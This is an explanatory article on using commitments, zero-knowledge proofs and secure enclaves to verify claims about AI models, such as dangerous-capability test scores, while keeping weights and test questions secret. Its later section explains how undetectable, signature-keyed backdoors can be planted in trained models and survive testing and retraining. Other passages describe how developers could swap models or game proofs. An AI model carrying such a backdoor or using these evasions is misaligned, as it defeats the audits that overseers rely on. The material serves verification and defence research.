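# Cryptographic and secure-hardware methods for proving claims about AI models without revealing them

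## The problem and the tools proposed for it

Cryptographers and chip designers have found several ways to prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Researchers have proposed applying these methods to artificial intelligence (AI), so that a developer could prove a claim about a model, such as its score on a test or what data it was trained on, while keeping the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) secret.

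Suppose a developer announces that it has stopped work on a new model because, in internal tests, the model gave detailed help with making a dangerous pathogen. The announcement may be true, or it may be an honest mistake by staff who are not biologists, a boast, or an attempt to bring on rules that would hurt competitors. Reading the test transcripts would do much to settle the question, but if the claim is true, the developer should never publish them. Without them, governments and rival developers have only the developer's word.

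In April 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave its new Mythos Preview model only to a handpicked group of companies because it worried about the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Outsiders could check that worry to some extent. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in turning known flaws into working attacks. Biological risks are harder to check this way because, as Bricman's *Hashmarks* (2023) pointed out, an ordinary public benchmark on bioterrorism, with the correct answers attached, would amount to a handbook on the subject.

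Two papers from 2020 set out the problem in general terms. One of them, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., April 2020), looks for ways developers could support claims about their systems. It defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess using evidence and arguments. Its proposals cover institutions (outside audits, for instance), software and hardware, and the technical ones include encrypted computation and secure enclaves. The paper uses "verify" to mean showing that a claim is likely or unlikely, whereas a cryptographer would want near certainty. It also acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified, and the pathogen announcement may well contain one.

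That December Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, described a wider goal. Structured transparency means controlling who can learn what, when they can learn it, and what they can do with it. The paper breaks this into five parts:

- input privacy: whoever processes the information cannot see it;
- output privacy: whoever reads the result cannot work back to the inputs;
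- input verification: the reader can check where the inputs came from;
- output verification: the reader can check the processing;
- flow governance: the parties control who may change the arrangement.

The usual remedy is to show the evidence to a trusted auditor, but Trask and colleagues identify three problems with this. Once the auditor has a copy of the transcripts, the developer has no technical control over what happens to it (the copy problem). The developer also can't share only the relevant fact, because it isn't convincing without its context (the bundling problem). Similarly, showing a driver's licence to prove your age also reveals your address. Bundling is especially serious in the pathogen case, because the passage that would prove the danger is itself dangerous. Finally, someone has to oversee the auditor (the recursive oversight problem).

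One example of success is the bomb-sniffing dog, which can report that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents. Handlers can rely on the dog because they have tried it on bags they packed themselves. A test of a model's pathogen knowledge would need a similar record of trials, which only biologists can supply.

Evaluators may also want to hide their test questions from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives two reasons. Questions that leak into training data make later scores meaningless, and questions on national-security subjects can be harmful in themselves. The paper calls it a mutual privacy problem when each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The usual safeguards are contracts and promises not to log the questions, but *Double Blind Evals* (2026)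 notes that these depend on trust and might not prevent an accidental leak.

### Three claims in one announcement

"Our model gave dangerous biological help" contains three separate claims, and people easily take evidence for one as evidence for all of them.

The computation claim is that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write it as Output = Program(Input) in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. The claim is false if an employee edited the transcript or typed it by hand.

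The model claim is that the program was the model under discussion. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer has an incentive to swap versions, so that evaluators test one model and the public gets another. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, observe that customers who reach a model only through the provider's interface cannot tell whether the provider is running a cheaper one. In the pathogen case, the developer could have trained a small model on virology papers and attributed that model's alarming transcript to its general-purpose system, while the computation claim remained true of the small model.

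The danger claim is that the output would help someone cause harm. Even a perfect record of the computation would not show this, because the text might be convincing nonsense or repeat what any textbook contains. Allen and colleagues make the same point about weather data. A trusted computer can guarantee that a report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. Judging an output also takes context. Bucknall and colleagues recall that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, impressed people by drawing a unicorn in a graphics language, which looks less remarkable given that its training data may have included many such drawings of animals.

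A developer can turn part of the claim about a model's danger into a claim about a computation. If biologists write questions and an answer key beforehand, "the model answered 45 of 50 questions correctly" is a claim of this kind, and outsiders need to trust only the biologists who wrote the key. This works better for high scores than for low ones, because a model that can produce the correct answers may not do so on the test. Bricman acknowledges that his testing method cannot ensure the honesty of the party under test.

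### Commitments

A commitment is a short fingerprint of secret data. The owner publishes the fingerprint and keeps the data secret, but cannot later change the data without detection. Commitments are usually made with a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a string of fixed length and that nobody knows how to reverse.

To commit to a message *m*, the prover (the party that makes the claim) picks a long random string *r*, computes the hash *c* = H(*m*, *r*) and publishes *c*. To open the commitment, the prover gives *m* and *r* to the verifier (the party that checks), who recomputes the hash and compares it with *c*. Balan and colleagues describe two properties that make commitments useful. A commitment is hiding if *c* reveals nothing about *m*, and binding if the prover cannot open *c* to a different message. Binding requires that it be hard to find two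 inputs with the same hash, and hiding requires that *r* be long and random.

Without *r*, a short or predictable message has almost no protection. Ed Felten, then chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, used Social Security numbers to illustrate this in a 2012 post for the agency. Only about a billion nine-digit numbers exist, so a laptop can hash them all and find the match within minutes. If the message is "yes" or "no", the search takes at most two attempts. A developer that published the bare hash of a pathogen's name would in effect reveal the name, since anyone could hash every pathogen on a list and find the match.

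The random string also has to stay secret until the opening. Felten first called it a "salt", but withdrew the word when a commenter objected that password systems store the salt openly next to the hash. A public salt stops an attacker from preparing one table of hashes in advance, but the attacker can still guess at a particular entry. With a secret *r* of 256 random bits, the attacker would have to search 2<sup>256</sup> possibilities even for a yes-or-no message.

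Bricman proposed "hashmarks", which are published test questions on dangerous topics with hashed answers. A developer can hash its model's answers and see which ones match. Because anyone must be able to compute the hashes, they can't depend on a secret string. Bricman instead uses the question itself as the salt and chooses a deliberately slow hash function, which allows about one attempt per minute on one processor core. This helps somewhat against guessing, but trying a list of 10,000 chemical names would still take only a week on one core or ten minutes on a thousand, and an attacker could ask a language model to put the most likely names first.

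Anthropic already uses commitments for dangerous information, namely the software flaws that its models find. According to its *About this dashboard* page, it hashes a description of each flaw, publishes the hash, and reveals the description when the disclosure window closes. The list of hashed fields includes no random string, so secrecy depends on nobody guessing a long technical report word for word, which is probably a safe assumption. The ledger of published hashes held 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026.

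None of those hashes proves that a flaw is real, because one can commit to a mistaken claim as easily as to a correct one. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings from the same program by that date and, according to Anthropic, confirmed 6,009 of them (94.2%). Hashing also doesn't prevent someone from committing to many contradictory statements and later revealing only the convenient one, which is a good reason for Anthropic's rule that hashes are never removed from the ledger.

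### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a commitment alone, the verifier learns nothing until the prover reveals the data. A zero-knowledge proof lets the prover show that the hidden data has some property and never reveal it. For the pathogen case the statement might read: "the model whose weights have this commitment answered at least 45 of the 50 questions behind that commitment correctly." Balan and colleagues list three requirements:

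- Completeness: if the statement is true and both parties follow the rules, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can make an honest verifier accept, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

The idea goes back to a 1985 conference paper by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff. The full version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), allows a proof a tiny chance of error instead of requiring certainty. In one of its examples, a prover with a false claim has to guess *n* coin flips that the verifier keeps hidden, and succeeds with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, which is less than one in a million for twenty flips.

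Goldwasser and colleagues also made "learns nothing" precise. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced everything it saw by itself, in reasonable time, knowing only that the statement is true. This must hold even for verifiers that cheat. In the coin-flip example, an honest verifier learns nothing extra, but one that substitutes a number of its own choosing might learn something about that number that it could not have worked out alone. To prevent this, they designed a more careful protocol for the same problem.

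Their first examples came from number theory. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, then showed that, if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains the statements that a computer can check quickly once someone supplies the right evidence. A claim about a model's output on a given prompt is such a statement, since anyone with the weights and the prompt could run the model again. So in principle both the computation claim and the model claim are provable, the latter through a commitment to the weights. For decades, though, such proofs required too much computation to be practical for a model with billions of weights. The claim "this text would help a terrorist" has no comparable check unless someone replaces it with an exact test, such as an answer key.

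The statement being proved can also reveal too much, even when the proof is flawless. Trask and colleagues list protection against this separately, as output privacy. Bricman describes a test that reports only the number of correct answers. An attacker changes one answer and retakes the test, and if the score drops, the old answer was right. After enough rounds, the attacker has a good part of the answer key.

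### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside. Phones have long used enclaves to protect face recognition data. An attestation is a statement, signed with a key held in the chip, that identifies the software in the enclave. A verifier can check the signature remotely. In the pathogen case, the developer would load the model, the biologists would load their questions and answer key, and software that both sides had inspected would release only the score.

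Outsiders have to trust more people with a secure enclave than with a zero-knowledge proof, which depends only on cryptographic assumptions. Allen and colleagues point out that the chip's manufacturer could issue a valid attestation for a fake enclave. They also note that current server designs give little protection against someone with physical access to the machine, so whoever runs the data center has to guard it. In the pathogen case, this is a concern if the data center belongs to the developer, because outsiders would then be relying on the developer whose claims they want to check.

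Enclaves are attractive because they are fast. Allen and colleagues cite an overhead below 7% for running a language model with 8 billion weights in an enclave on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. Two purely cryptographic alternatives also hide the inputs. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result while keeping their own inputs secret, but they exchange so many messages that a leading system needs about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion weights. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data that stays encrypted, but even simple calculations then require a lot of computing, and a large model performs billions of them for every token.

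Enclaves were not always an option for large models either. In 2020, when enclaves were a feature of general-purpose hardware, Brundage and colleagues urged industry to develop security features for specialized AI chips. NVIDIA, the main maker of such chips, made an enclave mode generally available on its H100 processor in June 2024.

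## How a model's computation becomes a zero-knowledge proof

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that each multiply their input by large grids of weights (matrices) and apply a few non-linear functions such as exponentials. Running a text through all the layers, called a forward pass, gives a score for every possible next token. To prove a forward pass, the prover rewrites it as a long list of equations between whole numbers and convinces the verifier that it knows secret numbers that satisfy all of them.

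Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that three building blocks recur in these proofs: commitments, a protocol for checking long sums (sumcheck), and a protocol for checking entries against a table (lookup). In *Sable* (2026), Solberg combined them into a working prover for models whose weights anyone can download, such as the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B.

### Rounding the model to whole numbers

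A proof needs a function with exactly one right answer for each input, but models normally compute with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Every operation rounds its result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Solberg points out that the output therefore depends on the software and on how many requests the GPU handles at once, and that a difference large enough to change one token changes all the text after it.

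The prover therefore works with a quantized version of the model, which has been rounded to use only whole numbers. In Sable, each weight is stored as an integer between −127 and 127, and all the weights in a column share a scale, which is a power of two. With a scale of 1/256, for example, a weight of 0.3137 becomes 80, which stands for 0.3125. Every later rounding and the choice of the next token also follow exact rules.

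The equations hold in a finite field, which here means the whole numbers modulo a prime. Modulo 97, numbers wrap around after 96, so 100 is the same as 3. Division works too. For example, half of 1 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is the same as 1.

Wrapping around could let a prover cheat by replacing a step's true result of 100 with 3, since every equation modulo 97 would still hold. Sable uses the prime 2,130,706,433, which fits in one 32-bit machine word and so keeps the arithmetic fast. A sum inside one of its matrix products can reach about 530 million, and some other quantities come closer to the limit, so Solberg attaches bounds to every equation to rule out wrapping. Earlier provers such as zkLLM used primes of about 256 bits, which are large enough to hold any number a model produces. According to Xia and colleagues, each multiplication then takes several machine operations.

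### Sumcheck

An entry in a matrix product is a sum, often of thousands of terms. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. A small example modulo 97 shows how it works. Let

*g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *xy* + 3,

and let the prover claim that the values of *g* over the four inputs made of zeros and ones add up to 17. (They do: 3 + 3 + 5 + 6.)

1. The prover adds up over *y* only, leaves *x* open as a variable *X*, and sends the result, 5*X* + 6. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 6 and 11, and checks that they add up to 17.
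2. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and computes 5 × 10 + 6 = 56. The prover now has to show that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) = 56.
3. The prover sends *g*(10, *Y*), which is 23 + 10*Y*. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 again and checks that 23 + 33 = 56.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and computes 23 + 70 = 93. It then works out *g*(10, 7) for itself: 20 + 70 + 3 = 93. The numbers match, and it accepts.

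This saves no work with only four terms, but a sum of a billion terms takes only about thirty rounds and a single evaluation of *g* at the end.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 18. It can't send 5*X* + 6, because the verifier would get 17. It has to send another line, such as 6*X* + 6, which gives 6 + 12 = 18. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at *X* = 0. If the verifier picks 0, the prover's next claim is true, so it can avoid detection. If the verifier picks 10, the prover must claim that the value is 66 when it is really 56, so it needs another false line. It might send 23 + 20*Y*, since 23 + 43 = 66. If the verifier then picks 7, this line gives 163, which is 66 modulo 97, but *g*(10, 7) is 93, so the verifier rejects.

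The chance of escaping is at most 1 in 97 per round, and at most 2 in 97 over both. In general, with *n* rounds and polynomials of degree at most *d*, it is at most *nd* divided by the size of the field. Sable keeps the model's numbers modulo its 31-bit prime but draws these challenges from a larger field of about 2<sup>124</sup> elements, each made up of four such numbers. With thirty rounds and polynomials of degree 3, the chance of escaping is below 2<sup>−117</sup>.

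### Matrix products and lookup tables

The function *g* can also be read as a table of its values at the four inputs, which are 3, 3, 5 and 6. It is the only polynomial with these values that has degree at most one in each variable. Every table of numbers has such a polynomial, called its multilinear extension. The extension's value at a point such as (10, 7) depends on every entry in the table, and changing a single entry changes the extension's value at nearly every point if the field is large.

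This reduces a whole matrix product to one sum. To check that *C* = *AB*, the verifier picks a random point (*r*, *s*), and the prover shows by sumcheck that

*C*(*r*, *s*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *A*(*r*, *k*) · *B*(*k*, *s*),

where the letters now stand for the extensions of the three matrices. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the larger products for a text of 4,096 tokens takes about 580 billion multiplications. The prover has to do them anyway to get the result, but the extra work for the sumcheck grows only with the size of the two input matrices, which together hold about 163 million numbers.

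The sumcheck leaves the prover with a claim about *A* and a claim about *B*, each at one point. *A* is the output of the previous step, so the claim about it becomes the starting point for checking that step. The proof works backward this way from the last layer to the input text. *B* holds weights, which the verifier cannot see, so the verifier checks the claim about them later, against the commitment.

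Exponentials, square roots and rounding don't fit into equations of this kind. For an exponential, the prover and verifier agree on a public table of inputs and correctly rounded outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. For rounding, the table is a list of allowed remainders. Dividing 1,003 by 16 and rounding down gives 62, because 1,003 = 62 × 16 + 11 and 11 is in the table. A prover who wrote 61 would need a remainder of 27, which isn't in the table.

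There may be hundreds of billions of lookups, so the verifier cannot go through them one by one. Sable uses a method called LogUp, which turns all of them into an equation between fractions. Suppose the table contains 3, 5 and 6 and the prover looked up 3, 3 and 5. Then

1/(*Z* − 3) + 1/(*Z* − 3) + 1/(*Z* − 5) = 2/(*Z* − 3) + 1/(*Z* − 5) + 0/(*Z* − 6).

The left side has one fraction per lookup, and on the right the prover states how often it used each entry. If it had looked up a 4, the left side would contain 1/(*Z* − 4), which nothing on the right could cancel, and the two sides would differ for almost every *Z*. The verifier tests a random one. (For pairs of numbers, a random multiplier first combines each pair into one number.)

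Sums wrap around here too. Ninety-seven copies of 1/(*Z* − 4) add up to zero modulo 97, so a prover could hide a false entry by using it 97 times. To prevent this, Solberg splits the lookups into groups of at most 2<sup>30</sup>, since it counts about 700 billion of them for a text of 16,384 tokens, far more than Sable's prime.

### Committing to the weights

The prover needs a polynomial commitment, which lets it reveal one value of the weights' polynomial, at a point the verifier chooses later, and prove that this value matches the committed weights. An ordinary hash commitment would only let the prover reveal the whole message.

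The prover can compute such a value by repeatedly folding the table in half. Suppose the table is 3, 3, 5, 6 and the point is (10, 7). Folding with 10 combines each entry at *x* = 0 with its partner at *x* = 1: (1 − 10) × 3 + 10 × 5 = 23, and (1 − 10) × 3 + 10 × 6 = 33. Folding 23 and 33 with 7 gives (1 − 7) × 23 + 7 × 33 = 93, the same value as before.

To make the folding checkable, the prover first doubles the table's length with an error-correcting code, which ensures that any two different tables, once encoded, differ in more than half of their positions. It then builds a Merkle tree by hashing pieces of the encoded table, hashing those hashes in groups, and repeating until it has a short list of hashes. The commitment is a fingerprint of that list. The prover also commits to the shorter table after each fold, and at the end the verifier checks random positions to see whether each table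 came from the one before it. A prover who swapped in other weights would have to pass all of these checks, and Sable makes 153 of them in every column of weights.

The commitment ties the proof to one set of weights, but the verifier still has to know which model those weights belong to. For an open model, anyone can recompute the commitment. If the model is secret, the developer in the pathogen case could commit to its small virology model and still produce valid proofs. One remedy is to use the same commitment for the product sold to customers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. If evaluators and customers checked their proofs against the same commitment, the developer could not use different models for the two groups.

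None of the steps so far hides anything by itself. In the small example, the verifier learns from the message 5*X* + 6 that the two entries with *x* = 0 add up to 6. The spot checks also reveal pieces of the stretched weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal every weight, so Sable is meant only for open models. As Allen and colleagues complain, people in cryptocurrency often call a proof "ZK" when it is short but not zero-knowledge.

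To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover mixes random values into the tables before committing to them. For the sumcheck, it also commits to a random polynomial and runs the protocol on a combination of that polynomial and the one being summed, so that its messages look random. FlashProve hides the weights, though according to Solberg one commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches of requests.

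### The Fiat-Shamir method

In the protocol described so far, the verifier has to be online to send random numbers, about a million of them for a Sable proof. Worse, a record of the exchange would convince nobody else, because outsiders could not tell whether the two sides had agreed on the numbers beforehand. If several governments wanted to check the pathogen claim, the developer would have to run the protocol with each one.

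The Fiat-Shamir method replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes. The prover hashes the statement, the commitments and all its messages so far, and uses the result as the next challenge. In the small example, the prover would hash everything up to and including 5*X* + 6 and use the result in place of the verifier's 10. The prover can't choose its message to suit the challenge, because changing the message changes the challenge. The finished proof is a file that anyone can check at any time by recomputing the hashes.

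However, a dishonest prover can now make many attempts in private. Modulo 97, a prover who claims 18 could try different false lines until the hash produced a number that let one pass, which would take about a hundred attempts. Large fields therefore matter even more here than in a live exchange. Solberg puts the soundness error of Sable at 2<sup>−103</sup>. This figure includes the effect of a hash puzzle that makes each attempt at the final spot checks take about a billion times more computation. Someone who computed 2<sup>64</sup> hashes would succeed with a probability of at most 2<sup>−39</sup>, or about one in 550 billion.

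This calculation assumes the hash function gives truly random outputs, which no real function does. It also assumes the software hashes everything it should, and researchers have broken real systems that left something out of the hash.

### What a valid proof leaves open

The proof covers the rounded, integer version of the model, whose outputs can differ from the original's. On a standard sample of Wikipedia text, Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B assigned the highest probability to the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, so the two will often write different replies to the same prompt. Test scores change much less. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored at most 1.6 percentage points below the originals.

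How much the rounding matters depends on the claim. If the rounded model answers 45 of the 50 pathogen questions correctly, the developer has a model that can do this, whatever the original would have scored. If the rounded model scores low, the original might still do better.

Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a proof about an integer version isn't about the model customers use, and that an honest provider can't produce a proof when the two versions disagree. Each such failure also reveals something about the hidden computation. Solberg's answer is to serve customers the integer version. Song instead checks random samples of the original floating-point computation and allows for rounding error, but at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. For a claim about a dangerous capability, an exact proof about a slightly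 different model seems preferable.

The proof also covers only what the statement specifies. A proof that "the committed model produced this committed text from some secret prompt" would still be valid if the developer had pasted a virology paper into the prompt, run the model a thousand times and proved only the one alarming reply, or cut the reply off just before the model added that it had made the method up. Solberg deals with such tricks by adding conditions to the statement. The verifier sees the whole prompt, helps determine the random numbers used to pick tokens, and checks that the reply ended where the rules say it should.

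When the claim is a test score, the order of steps also matters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the auditor first fixes the scoring method, the developer then commits to the weights, and the auditor chooses the test material last. This stops the developer from training the model on the test. The test material is public in this protocol, which would be unsuitable for questions about pathogens. Those questions would have to be kept secret under a separate commitment, and the proof would have to cover both the questions and the weights.

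A zero-knowledge proof still reveals that the statement is true. In the pathogen case, a would-be attacker would learn that a model with this ability exists and which company to steal it from. The statement may also reveal technical details. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, for example, the auditor knows the model's architecture, meaning the number, size and type of its layers.

The proof also doesn't show that the score is a good measure of the danger. It would be just as valid if the 50 pathogen questions were too easy or the answer key contained mistakes.

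Finally, the theorems apply to a protocol, and the code that people run may not match it. The FlashProve team proved its protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. But Pogorelec reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code agree. One of the two verifiers comes with a Lean proof that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. The prover has no such proof. A faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights, so the developer has to rely on ordinary code review to protect its secrets.

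### Undetectable backdoors

Suppose the developer proves that its model refused all of 10,000 requests for help with pathogens. The model could still contain a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes its behaviour on inputs prepared with a secret key. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that testing cannot rule out such backdoors.

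In one example, a bank hires a firm to train a program for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate program but keeps a secret key that lets it change a few digits of any application so that the program approves it. This works using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The program checks for a valid signature in an inconspicuous part of the input, such as the last digits of the loan amount. If it finds one, it gives the answer the firm wants. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as a program without this check. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two programs differ.

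This works for any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes), but only against people who test the program from outside. Someone who could read the weights might find the signature check. For some simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that even the weights and training data would not help someone detect the tampering. In this attack, a malicious trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's starting random numbers. In one version, distinguishing these numbers from honestly generated ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The paper does not extend this stronger result to transformers.

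The theorem weakens claims that a model is safe far more than claims that it is dangerous. If a model has answered questions about pathogens correctly, those answers are still correct even if the model has a backdoor. But even a perfect proof that it refused 10,000 requests can't rule out that it would answer someone who holds the backdoor key.

Further training may not remove the backdoor either, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature version can survive it. Adding random noise to the inputs can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the key holder makes. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest verifying the training itself. That would also require checking the random numbers used in training, for instance by having the verifier supply them. This approach suits a customer who knows exactly which training procedure to ask for. They leave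 open the harder case in which the trainer also supplies the expertise, as AI developers do when they design their own training.

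## Proving a model's outputs and test scores: what the measurements show

Checking one of these proofs usually takes a few seconds at most. Generating one takes tens to thousands of times as long as running the model, so most researchers in this area try to make that step faster.

The work needed to prove a reply depends heavily on whether the developer proves it token by token or all at once. A language model generates a reply one token at a time, running a forward pass for each. Once the reply is complete, though, a single pass over the whole transcript computes the next-token scores at every position, because each position depends only on the text before it. The developer can prove that one pass and then show that each token in the reply follows from the scores under the agreed selection rule.

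### Speeds of the main systems

zkLLM (2024) proves one forward pass of a language model with up to 13 billion weights. Its developers reported 803 seconds for a text of 2,048 tokens, according to the comparison by Xia and colleagues. They used one A100, the generation of NVIDIA GPU before the H100. The proof takes up less than 200 kilobytes.

*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) presents a prover designed to work for almost any neural network. General-purpose proof systems can do this by turning the whole model into one set of equations, but Chen and colleagues estimate that proving a single inference with Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, could take hundreds of hours that way. ZKTorch instead splits a model into standard operations, each with its own specialized proof, and folds the many small proofs into one. It supports 61 types of layer, which covers image recognizers as well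 as language models. It is still slow. When Xia and colleagues ran it on an ordinary processor, one simple block of a network took 400 seconds.

Two other systems started from small language models. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) describes one that takes 21.8 seconds on a server without a GPU to prove a pass of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, over an input that was probably 32 tokens long. DeepProve (2026) proves a complete reply all at once. Its developers reported proving 174 tokens a minute for the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a Google model with 270 million weights, also without a GPU.

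Xia and colleagues reran some of these systems. DeepProve reached 57 tokens a minute, close to the 64 its developers had reported for the same setting. But its timer starts only after the program has run the integer model and recorded all the intermediate values. With that step included, a 512-token text took 1,615 seconds, or about 19 tokens a minute. DeepProve also needed 260 GB of memory for a 1,024-token text, and it failed on a model with 7 billion weights in every configuration they tried.

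zkLLM took an estimated 25.5 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion weights, based on timing one layer and multiplying by the model's 32 layers. That is nearly twice the time its developers reported for a larger model, though the code and graphics card were slightly different. The tested version of the code also accepts a proof even if someone has changed the weights, because it never ties the weight values to the claim. This is a fault in the software rather than the protocol, but a verifier who relied on that software would not know which model had produced the output.

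Proving time per token falls as texts get longer. In the same tests, doubling the text from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised zkLLM's proving time by only 42%, partly because some of the work depends only on the weights, which are the same for every text. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes ZK-DeepSeek, which goes further by proving the part about a weight matrix once and reusing that proof for later inputs.

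### Two faster systems from 2026

The comparison by Xia and colleagues also lists a much higher speed from a company called Attestable, which reports 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion weights, on one H100. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* examines the company's claims. Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and wrote that people had considered practical zero-knowledge proofs impossible until it solved the problem. But its technical post calls the benchmarks "alpha results" and gives a limit of 16,000 tokens of text, one-sixteenth of what the model can handle.

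According to the post, the proof covers a model that keeps its non-linear operations in floating point but uses 8-bit integers for its matrix products. So the proved model is again a slightly altered version of the original, though perhaps closer to it than a version that uses only integers.

It is less clear what the proof hides. The post does not name the proof system or include a soundness analysis, noze notes, so outsiders cannot check the claim of 100 bits of security or the zero-knowledge property. The benchmark does not show whether the proof can keep a model secret, because it used Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. As of August 12, Attestable had not released anything that would let others repeat the measurements.

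FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November, is better documented and, on the published figures, faster. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a speed of 110 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a small part of the network, and the model takes much less computation to run and to prove than its size suggests. Pogorelec puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

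| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | one A100 | 2.6 | – | under 0.2 MB |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | processor only | 1.5 | – | – |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 (124 million) | processor only | 2.9 | 1–3.7 s | – |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 (270 million) | processor only | 1.4 | 1–3.7 s | 13–18 MB |
| ZKTorch | one network block | processor only | 400 s in total | 0.07 s | 0.015 MB |
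| Attestable | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | one H100 | 53 | 0.2–0.6 s | 4.6–8.3 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | one H100 | 110 | – | – |

These figures come from different hardware, text lengths and security levels, so the ratio between two rows doesn't measure how much better one method is. They do show that proofs are now feasible for models of a commercially useful size. zkLLM and FlashProve are the most relevant to the pathogen case because both are designed to hide the weights of large models.

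### From single outputs to a test score

A test score combines many outputs, and the developer has to prove the combination as well. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, worked out a general scheme for this. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the prover can send as a file.) It works as follows:

1. The developer converts the model to a standard file format. Software called ezkl turns this file into equations and produces two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them.
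2. The developer runs the test in the ordinary way and saves every input and output.
3. For each question, the developer proves that a model whose weights have a certain hash turns this input into this output.
4. The developer combines the proofs and publishes the score with the hash.

A customer who later doubts that the product is the tested model can send the developer one of the product's replies and ask for a proof that the tested model produced it. The developer fails the challenge if it can't provide a proof with the tested model's hash.

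How much outsiders learn depends on the fourth step. The simplest option is to publish all the proofs together. This reveals every output, so outsiders could look for things the developer didn't report, such as whether a face recognition system with a good average score does badly on some groups of people. In the pathogen case, it would mean publishing the dangerous answers, so the developer would need the most private option that South and colleagues describe, which is an additional proof that all the individual proofs are valid and that the outputs add up to the stated score. Only the score then becomes public. This takes more computation, and someone has to check that the scoring program is right. The scheme also treats the test questions as public, so a pathogen test would again need separate commitments to the questions and the answer key.

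Grading can be harder to prove than the model's answers. For a multiple-choice test, the scoring program only has to compare letters. South and colleagues also tried HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short programs and the grader has to run each one to see if it works. If biologists judge long written answers, no proof can cover their judgment. A second model could do the grading, and the developer could prove its computation too, but outsiders would then have to trust that it grades answers about pathogens correctly.

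The experiments used small models. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the proofs for the whole test took up less than 100 MB. The largest language model was a small copy of GPT-2, which needed a separate proof for every token. The developer can generate these proofs in parallel because it already has the full text when it starts proving.

Matching hashes show that two outputs came from the same weights, but not that the model is as large as it looks. Xia and colleagues cite a 2026 attack in which a provider keeps the advertised architecture but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model, and the proofs remain valid. A customer who paid for a large model has reason to complain, but the attack doesn't undermine a high test score, because a small model that can answer the pathogen questions is at least as worrying as a large one.

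### Committing before the auditor picks the questions

In the zkLLMPoT protocol of Liang and colleagues, the developer first commits to the model's weights. The auditor then chooses the test material, and the developer proves the model's loss on it.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the sum of −ln *p* over all the scored tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if its probability was close to 1, and a lot if its probability was close to 0. For a test with an answer key, only the tokens of the correct answers are scored.

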